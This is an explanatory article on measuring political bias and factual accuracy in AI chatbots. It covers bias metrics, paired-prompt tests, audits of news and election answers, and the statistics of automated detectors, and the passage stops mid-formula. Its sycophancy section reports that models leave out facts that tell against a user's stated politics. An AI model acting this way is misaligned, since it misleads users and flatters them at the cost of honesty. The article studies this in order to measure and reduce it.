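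Suppose a chatbot is asked what happened after City X raised its minimum wage, and the neutral pool has 10 facts. The left-leaning article has two biased facts: one departing business owner had just bought a yacht, and the policy's main opponent once underpaid his staff. The right-leaning article has one biased fact, that the mayor has never run a business. All three are true. The chatbot's answer contains eight facts. Five come from the neutral pool, one is the yacht purchase, one is the mayor's lack of business experience, and one matches nothing in the reference answers.

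Coverage = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5

BiasRatio = 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25

SBias (left) = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

SBias (right) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0

The centre article has no biased facts, so the question doesn't count towards the centre's average.

The answer repeats one biased fact from each side, yet the right's SBias is twice the left's. Gaps this large are common because each side averages only 0.9 biased facts per question. BiasRatio has a different weakness because neutral facts dilute it. Adding four more would lower it from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the answer would still include the yacht and the remark about the mayor.

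Coverage can also hide a one-sided omission. The five neutral facts could include the 20% rise in earnings and leave out the relocations, or the reverse, without changing any of the three scores. An evaluator could fix this by calculating Coverage separately for the neutral facts that favour each side.

### What counts as a biased fact

Lai and colleagues tested the labels by having five people vote on each of 594 stance-specific facts. The majority called 17% of them biased. Agreement among the five was 0.46 on a version of kappa suited to lopsided votes and 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa. The automatic detector agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.45 on held-out facts, while a single person agreed with the majority of the other four at 0.35. The detector therefore predicts the panel's verdict about as well as a person can, but another panel might well reach different verdicts.

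The measured amount of bias also depends on the detector's threshold. The detector labels a fact biased if it estimates the probability of bias to be at least 0.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would label 1,731 more facts biased, about a third more, and raising it to 0.35 would remove 809. The same threshold applies to every model, so comparisons between models are safer than claims about how biased answers are overall.

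A more serious concern is that PoliFrameQA is probably better at finding loaded statements than plain facts that someone has chosen to sway the reader. Annotators were instructed to judge whether a fact's wording or framing made it biased. One statement that the whole panel called biased was "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy", which is a judgement about a politician more than a fact about him. The detector's instructions also recommend low scores for direct quotations and for specific details such as names and numbers. But Fan and colleagues found nearly half of the informational bias in news within quotations, and the yacht is a specific detail.

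### What the models repeated

These are the results for four open models on the full set of questions. TxGemma is an odd choice, since its developers designed it for drug research.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right | Right minus centre, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 | −0.013 to 0.075 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 | −0.035 to 0.053 |
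| TxGemma 9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 | −0.016 to 0.072 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 | −0.027 to 0.061 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest Coverage, 0.587, and the highest BiasRatio, 0.113. Lai and colleagues left it out of the rankings because it had also written the reference answers.

The models repeated roughly half or more of the biased facts, which is good evidence that slant in the sources carries over into the answers. They repeated neutral facts at about the same rate. The comparison is rough because the two rates average over different questions, but it suggests that these models did little to filter out biased facts but didn't favor them.

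The evidence that models favour one side's biased facts is much weaker. Lai and colleagues report that all four models repeated right-leaning biased facts more often than centre ones, but the confidence interval for every gap includes zero, so none is significant on its own. Repeating the test on 100 questions with different random seeds made the pattern look even less stable. DeepSeek's gap on those questions was 0.11 in the original run, then −0.10 and −0.06 in two new ones.

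Lai and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in Llama 2 and Qwen2, using 500 of the questions. Two methods changed only the prompt, either asking for neutrality or explaining how left, centre and right reporting differ. With either prompt, Qwen2's BiasRatio fell from 0.100 to about 0.07, and its Coverage fell from 0.540 to between 0.43 and 0.45. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered Qwen2's BiasRatio to 0.024 and its Coverage to 0.206. They also trained Llama 2 with a form of reinforcement learning, which gave results between those of the prompts and DPO.

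The study concludes that these methods reduced bias mostly by shortening the answers. Coverage did fall every time, but after DPO, both models' SBias scores rose for all three sides. This is puzzling because a shorter answer with a smaller share of biased facts should contain fewer biased facts. Word counts for the retrained models would help show whether their answers were shorter.

Newer and larger models were no less biased. Across eight Llama and Qwen models from 2023 to 2025, with up to 72 billion parameters, BiasRatio ranged from 0.079 to 0.120. It was 0.100 for both Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B, and rose from 0.079 for Llama 2 7B to 0.118 for Llama 3.1 8B. In several of the newer models, centre facts had the highest SBias, which is another reason to doubt that the models generally lean right.

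These results come from English-language news about US politics. Each question comes with one article per side, whereas a real search might return five from one side and none from the other. AllSides rates outlets, so its label may not fit a particular article. The larger models were all open, and the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Making the opposite request

An evaluator who has no set of facts for comparison can send the chatbot two matching requests from opposite sides and compare the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, including the healthcare policies of the two main US parties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other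 would get a low score. The test separately scored refusals and whether replies acknowledged opposing arguments.

Anthropic tested its own and competitors' models for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably affect the result.

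As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. Graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. The two models could also differ about what the test required. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between their results was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

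Phan and colleagues created 1,000 pairs of requests from 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one pair, GPT-5.5 criticized Christianity in detail but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and criticized particular laws and movements instead.

The *Sentiment Consistency* score measures how similar the two replies are in rhetoric and framing, and *Helpfulness Consistency* measures how fully the model does what the user asked. A model could score well on the first by hedging everything, or on the second by arguing whatever it is told to, so a good result requires high scores on both.

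| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's even-handedness test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and all three scored 90% or 91%. The same model can look almost unbiased or heavily biased depending on whether the grader compares effort or rhetoric.

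Helpfulness Consistency also has a misleading name, because it is the average score of individual replies. A model that fully helped with every left-wing topic and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped with both. Reporting each side's average separately would show the difference.

The last row of the table shows the effect of *consistency training*, which used about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, a judge model placed each reply on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one, and the reward was highest at 3. The training then calculated

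reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

An empty or broken reply earned nothing, however balanced it was. For the other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

Part of the improvement may come from training on the same list of slanting techniques that the test's judge uses, but the model's score on Anthropic's test also rose, from 82% to 98%. Adding Anthropic's public system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 helped less than training did, raising Sentiment Consistency to 50.8% but lowering Helpfulness Consistency to 52.4%.

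The method assumes that a fair reply lies halfway between the two examples. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the halfway point will lean right. The topic pairs, which include empathy and logic, Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, and Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, involve a similar assumption. Fair accounts of two politicians, for example, may differ because their records differ.

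### Grading one reply at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades replies without comparing them in pairs. Its prompts, about 500 in all, cover 100 topics, with five versions of a question for each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for five faults. The closest to informational bias is *asymmetric coverage*, emphasizing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one.

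o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions, especially strongly liberal ones, produced more. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common faults.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use showed signs of political bias. The total includes replies about subjects like recipes and spreadsheets. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political replies could be biased. The test also leaves out web search, so it can't detect slant that comes from the articles a chatbot retrieves.

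### When the user's views change the facts

An evaluator can also keep the question and the facts the same and change only what the chatbot knows about the user. This tests for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its replies to the user's views. Fu and colleagues tested 13 models this way, using 450 invented news items like the one about City X, each with evidence for both sides. The table gives the share of replies that the judge models flagged for selection bias, or one-sided omission.

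| What the model knew about the user | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Political identity | 20% |
| Opinion on the issue | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

The news item was the same each time, so the extra omissions must have come from the information about the user. This is some of the clearest evidence that a user's politics can affect which true facts a chatbot reports. The exact rates may not apply to ordinary questions, because the prompt asked the models for an opinion on the news item, which invites some slant.

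Models that responded strongly to a user's stated opinion tended to respond less to the user's identity, and vice versa. Llama 3.3 70B shifted strongly towards users' stated opinions but relatively little towards the views their identity might suggest. Kimi K2.5 shifted strongly towards the views suggested by identity and slightly away from stated opinions. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning view, its reply moved to the right. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed this effect of identity.

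Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, found a much smaller effect. They stated a belief to six models before asking yes-or-no questions, and repeated this across ten topics. The questions were arranged so that answers would match the belief half the time if it had no influence. The answers matched it 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the topic. Telling a model to focus on evidence for or against the belief had a larger effect. Models then gave the answer the instruction favoured 63% to 84% of the time.

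The two studies used different models and measured different things. Adas and colleagues counted verdicts, while Fu and colleagues looked at the content of longer replies. An opinion could leave a chatbot's verdict unchanged and still affect which facts it mentions. The explanations in Adas and colleagues' study show how true facts can support a misleading answer. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, some models brought up spherical or hyperbolic geometry, which can justify a "no". The facts about curved surfaces are correct, but most people who ask this mean a triangle on a flat page.

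A chatbot may change its answer because a user has supplied new evidence, which isn't sycophancy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested this by giving Claude Sonnet evidence for or against positions such as continuing to frack in the United States. When the model reasoned step by step, under a prompt designed to reduce sycophancy, its agreement rose with supporting evidence and fell with opposing evidence. The opinions in Fu and colleagues' test used only evidence from the news item, so they gave the models no new reason to drop the other side's facts.

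### Who decides which facts matter

All of these methods depend on someone's idea of a fair reply, whether that person chooses the articles, pairs the topics or writes the grader's instructions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no neutral position exists, because a moderate view is also a political position and even inaction can favour one side. It still considers neutrality worth approximating. Anthropic also acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

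*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes letting the public judge neutrality, which it defines as the highest level of approval that people on opposing sides give equally. The argument is that facts alone can't settle disagreements about values, and that society benefits from having some sources of information that everyone trusts. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes related work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral.

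Readers' approval is a good measure of trust, but it doesn't reliably detect one-sided selection, because readers can't object to the omission of a fact they have never heard of and may dislike a relevant fact that hurts their side. Companies also have reasons to care about who is complaining. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its even-handedness while the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

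Balance can mislead when the evidence is much stronger on one side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but adds that it is fine for others to keep questioning it. Presenting both sides makes sense for opinions, but a birthplace is a matter of record. A paired-prompt test that expects equally strong evidence for both sides could penalize a model for accurately reporting that one side has weaker evidence. Phan and colleagues say that their training leaves consensus positions alone, but they accept that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus.

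*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) proposes a prompt for chatbots that retrieve documents. It includes a sound instruction not to accept a conclusion just because the document supporting it is longer or more forceful. Under the prompt, the model should also weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, and report disagreement if the question is genuinely contested. It is fair to apply the same standards to both sides, but weak evidence should not get as much weight as strong evidence. The model must also decide for itself whether a question is genuinely contested, which is often the hardest part.

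In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models shifted to false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. A measure of how often Llama asserted the scientific consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, while Mistral's replies hardly changed. Repeating that scientists agree is accurate but gives a sceptic no new evidence.

The right kind of balance depends on the question. If a user asks what share of businesses in City X reported moving, the answer is 12%, and the reply needs no opposing view. If the user asks why they moved, the reply should give each explanation as much weight as the evidence supports. If the user asks whether the wage rise was worth it, the answer depends partly on values, so a fair reply would include the main arguments on both sides.

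Evaluators can make their choices easier to challenge by working with people who disagree about the issue to list the relevant facts before reading any replies. If those people can't agree on whether a fact belongs on the list, evaluators can score the replies with and without it and report both results.

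## Auditing public chatbots with expert reviewers

Most of the tests described so far ran a model on prepared documents or prompts. Someone using a chatbot at home gets a finished product with its own search system, standing instructions and default settings, any of which can change the reply. An auditor tests this product by asking it realistic questions, saving the replies and having people who know the subject rate them.

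The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran an audit of this kind with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of replies to the questions that all the broadcasters shared. The meaning of that figure depends on choices the organisers made before the journalists rated any replies.

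### Choosing the questions

The broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, which were based on real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose the questions without considering difficulty and favoured topics that most broadcasters had covered. Some broadcasters added local questions, which the main figures exclude.

The rate of significant issues varied widely with the difficulty of the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of replies about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The six hardest questions averaged about 44% and the six easiest about 15%, so an auditor who asked only the hardest six would have found a rate about three times as high as one who asked only the easiest six.

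The news can also make questions harder. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, reported that chatbots failed 40% of its tests in June 2025 and 25% in July. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July may simply have had less fast-moving news. (Its failures include declining to answer.)

The form of a question also affects chatbots' accuracy. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. Four chatbots scored above 90% when they could choose from five options. In a separate one-day comparison, removing the options lowered accuracy by 16% to 17% on average. Models that scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored 19% to 70% when the questions contained subtle false premises. Real users misremember details, so an audit should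 include some flawed questions and report those results separately.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, audited chatbot answers about US elections in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones for each of ten states, put them to six chatbots in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 replies. They chose the states partly for their recent rule changes and controversies, so the results cover harder cases than a typical state would present.

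Their results from Utah show why it helps to ask about the same fact in more than one way. Utah requires mail voters to provide four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by verifying the signature. Of 12 replies to a direct question about the digits, 10 mentioned this fallback. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the fallback.

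### Fixing the product and the date

The broadcasters used the free versions of the four assistants with default settings and started a new chat for each question. They collected the replies between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists judged each reply against the facts as they stood on the day the assistant produced it.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test, which probably helped the assistants. Each question also began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." This may have hurt Gemini, which made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of its replies, often by crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been following the instruction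 in words only. Asking some of the questions without the instruction would have shown how much difference it made.

Other auditors use an application programming interface (API), a developer connection that lets a program send a chatbot thousands of questions. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five chatbots and questioned Meta's chatbot by hand. They warn that an API may lack the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards in the product that voters use.

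This difference led to a dispute over an audit by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims circulating online. They asked just before publishing each fact-check and again afterwards. Most of the models they asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, but corrected themselves once the fact-check was online.

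Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the chatbot could draw on published fact-checks, so the retest is weak evidence of what Gemini's users would have read when the claims were new. OpenAI also objected to the use of an API, and noted that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model can't examine a picture it hasn't received, but its reply should then state that instead of calling the picture real.

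Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months but did not say how many questions it had asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Its list has 33 entries from before the fact-checks and six from after. One entry can cover several models, as the Ryanair entry does, so 39 is not the number of faulty replies.

Results for a company's chatbot may not apply to its other products. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by other countries, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU's audit did not cover those summaries.

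A chatbot may also answer correctly one day and wrongly the next. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not measure this. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the charity Full Fact, asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and made consistency one of its five criteria. It found a handful of clear consistency failures. Several models also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

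### Writing the rating guide

A rating guide turns a general idea of quality into questions that different people can answer in the same way. The EBU's guide had five criteria:

| Criterion | What the journalist checked | Replies with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and direct quotes match their source | 20% |
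| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information and relevant viewpoints to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion versus fact | Whether it is clear which statements are opinions, and whose | 6% |
| Editorialising | Whether the reply adds a judgement that readers could attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of replies that referred to the broadcaster's content |

For each criterion, the journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". For the other criteria, a problem was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the reply. Any reply without a direct link to a source also counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if every statement in it was true.

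In May 2025, ChatGPT answered the Finnish broadcaster Yle's question about the Pope by naming Francis as the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church. Francis had died in April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made the same factual error for a Dutch broadcaster, in a reply that also gave the date of Francis's death.

ChatGPT left out context when it told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. The source recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Omitting the number 29 makes the effect look far smaller. The word "analysed" is also wrong, so a journalist could reasonably have marked the sentence as inaccurate too.

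The context criterion also covers informational bias. When asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but gave only one side's view. However, the criterion doesn't separate one-sided replies from those that just lack detail. Copilot had significant context issues in 23% of its replies, roughly double the rate of the other chatbots, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because its answers were the shortest. An auditor who wants to measure slant should ask raters to record which side an omission helps.

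Before rating replies to the ordinary questions, the ISD researchers wrote reference answers from official sources, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. They counted a reply as incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. This test is easier to apply than a general test of context, but it only works for questions that lead to a specific action. For news, auditors could start with the toolkit that the EBU published alongside its study, which describes a good reply and lists the ways replies fail.

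### Choosing the raters

The 271 journalists in the EBU study knew the news and the language, and could compare replies with their own organisations' reporting. That expertise was useful because some replies took hours to check.

The journalists who rated the replies were also judging how a possible competitor had used their employers' work. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over their content and regulators to consider action. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. The organisers hid the assistants' names, although journalists may have recognised some of them by their style. Broadcasters' own rules on impartiality also affected the ratings. Dutch evaluators objected to the phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change", which many readers would see nothing wrong with, because "positive"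 expresses a value and readers might attribute it to the broadcaster.

The share of replies with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the sets of ratings. With about 120 replies in each set, chance would usually move a rate of 45% by no more than nine points in either direction. The rest of the variation could come from the language, the available sources or how strict the journalists were, and the study was not designed to separate these causes.

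Each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant issue its journalists reported. This review helps remove false alarms, but it won't find serious errors in replies that a journalist passed. It would help to have a second person rate a random sample of all the replies and to report how often the two raters agree.

Adding outside raters would show whether the broadcasters were unusually strict. The auditor could also mix in unlabelled short answers written by journalists to see how many fail the same test. The EBU accepts that news organisations make similar mistakes, but points out that they have procedures for correcting them.

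In the ISD audit, a language model flagged possible faults for the ordinary questions, and seven analysts made the decisions. For the leading questions, the model assigned the ratings and analysts checked 5% of them, which saves the analysts time but leaves most of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

### What the 45% counts

The EBU published its raw counts, which make it possible to separate mistakes of fact from the other issues. The accuracy column in this table excludes faulty quotes:

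| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy, excluding quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most replies with significant issues but the fewest with significant factual errors. Its total is high mainly because of sourcing problems, and 42% of its replies had no direct link. When faulty quotes are also counted, all four assistants have error rates between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall share of replies with significant issues would fall from 45% to about 34%.

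Only 20% of replies had a significant problem with accuracy, but news coverage often gave the error rate as 45%, a figure that also includes true replies without a link. The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, reported that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". Sims, in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, wrote that around 45% of replies contained errors.

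The 20% is a share of replies, not of claims, so a reply with 20 claims and one seriously wrong date counts the same as a reply that is wrong throughout. On the other hand, it leaves out small mistakes. According to the raw counts, another 31% of replies had minor inaccuracies, so journalists found some factual error in about 48%. That is close to the 45% figure, but the two figures describe different groups of replies.

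The high scores that Suzgun and colleagues reported are compatible with the EBU's findings. A model gets full marks on a multiple-choice question for picking the right option, even if its ordinary reply to the same question would have had a broken link or lacked important background. The two studies also tested different models.

### Comparing one round with another

The BBC had run an earlier audit of the same four assistants, using replies from December 2024. The international results can't be compared with it directly, so the EBU compared only the BBC's own ratings, covering 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second:

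| Significant issue | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |

The overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy issues could be. The test also changed between rounds. The organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking news, which is difficult for assistants. This would make the improvement look larger than it was. The second round also used free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which are weaker than the paid or business versions used in the first, and this would make the improvement look smaller.

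The 45% figure describes products from mid-2025 and isn't a current rate. Free ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 by the time the study came out in October 2025. As of June 2026, the EBU's page for the study listed no later round.

### Election answers in English and Spanish

De la Fuente and colleagues collected their replies in June 2026. For ordinary questions in English, they rated 71% of replies accurate and complete, 16% incomplete, and 12% outdated or inaccurate. The results varied widely between chatbots:

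| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Fall in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

Each English figure comes from 150 replies, so chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but the gap between those two and the other four is much too large for that.

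Some errors could have caused people to lose their votes. Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Every model except Gemini gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for correcting a signature that officials could not verify. They gave it as five business days after the election, but the 2026 rule is five calendar days.

In Spanish, only 55% of replies were accurate and complete. Outdated and inaccurate replies rose only from 12% to 18%, and incomplete replies accounted for most of the rest of the decline in accurate and complete replies. Fact-checking the replies would therefore have missed most of the difference between the languages.

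The chatbots did better on leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. The researchers call this an encouraging best case because the claims were well known and each conversation had only one turn. The chatbots did worse on claims that news organisations had debunked less thoroughly. On a question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the claim.

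Findings about a chatbot's sources depend on what the auditor counts. In the ISD audit, 60% of the links in replies to ordinary questions went to government sources. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 replies from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Both findings could be true of the same chatbot, since a reply can cite several government pages without linking to the state's election website.

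### Checking sources and framing

Some audits rate only the sources that chatbots link to. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% went to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

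Those percentages don't measure how many replies were false. A chatbot could correctly explain that stem cells have not been shown to cure autism and still link to a clinic that sells them. Even then, the link is a problem because it makes the clinic seem authoritative and may send a desperate parent there. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe those clinics had created pages about stem cells to attract search traffic. An auditor would also have to rate the text of the replies to find out whether the chatbots repeated the clinics' claims.

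Framing is harder to audit because every fact may be correct. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, written for the World Association of News Publishers, Jordaan (2026) describes a test by the Norwegian company Factiverse. The company asked nine models about conspiracy theories surrounding the attacks of 22 July 2011, which killed 77 people in Norway. The models generally got the facts right and rejected the violence, but could then make the ideology behind it seem more respectable by explaining it in neutral-sounding terms. Factiverse calls this "Reject, then Launder". Jordaan doesn't report how often it happened.

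Despite the article's title, the other audits it covers measured different things. NewsGuard tested factual accuracy and found that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. One ISD investigation tested whether chatbots and AI companions challenged users who drifted towards extremism over several turns. Another, *Talking Points* (2025), found that almost a fifth of replies about the invasion of Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Jordaan says that test used five questions, but ISD's announcement describes a range of questions in five languages, so an audit's method is worth checking in the original.

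Raters asked only whether a reply is responsible would probably judge it by their own politics. They could instead mark the passage where the reply explains an extremist's reasoning, then check whether it attributes the claims to the extremist and includes the evidence against them. Raters might still disagree, but they would be judging the same passage.

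## Testing whether the detector can be trusted

Some audits, such as the ISD's, use a language model for part of the rating. Any rate from an automatic detector reflects the detector's mistakes as well as the chatbot's, so an evaluator has to measure the detector's mistakes before reporting the rate.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false. People check every claim and compare their labels with the detector's:

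| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All claims | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of false claims that the detector flags: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of true claims that it passes: 855 ÷ 950 = 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%.

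About 70% of the flags are wrong, even though the detector catches 80% of false claims and correctly passes 90% of true ones. True claims outnumber false ones 19 to 1, so even a 10% false alarm rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The detector classifies 89.5% of claims correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

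If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the same detector would flag 400 false claims and 50 true ones, and its precision would be 89%. Many benchmarks, including HaluCheck, contain equal numbers of sound and faulty examples, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on a chatbot that is usually right. When errors are rare, improving specificity helps precision most. In the original example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 34%, but a specificity of 96% would raise it to 51%.

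### Kappa and disagreement between experts

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The detector and the human labels agree on 89.5% of claims. If both sets of flags were shuffled at random among the claims, they would agree on 0.135 × 0.05 + 0.865 × 0.95 ≈ 82.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.895 − 0.829) ÷ (1 − 0.829) ≈ 0.39. The same detector would have a kappa of 0.70 on the test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, so kappas from test sets with different error rates aren't comparable.

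Kappa is harder to interpret when the labels concern bias. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a reply on City X's minimum wage should have mentioned the relocations. One may have read carelessly, the instructions may have been vague, or the reviewers may weigh jobs and wages differently. Any of these would lower kappa, so a low value doesn't show which is responsible. Having each reviewer label the same replies again a few weeks later can help separate them. Reviewers who give the same labels both times but still disagree with each other probably have a real difference of opinion, which better instructions won't remove.

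A high kappa can also be misleading, because reviewers with the same politics may overlook the same omission. When people disagree as much as they did over PoliFrameQA, a detector can match the majority's judgment without identifying bias.

The labelling process can also inflate agreement. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the judge model's verdict. This pulls their answers towards the judge's. In HalluDial, Luo and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.90 among three annotators who assessed the detectors' explanations, but one of the three was GPT-4o. Labellers should work without seeing the detector's output, and reports should give agreement between people separately from agreement with a model.

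### Recovering the true error rate

An evaluator who reported the share of flagged claims in the example would give an error rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests, can recover the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways a flag can arise. If π is the true share of false claims, then

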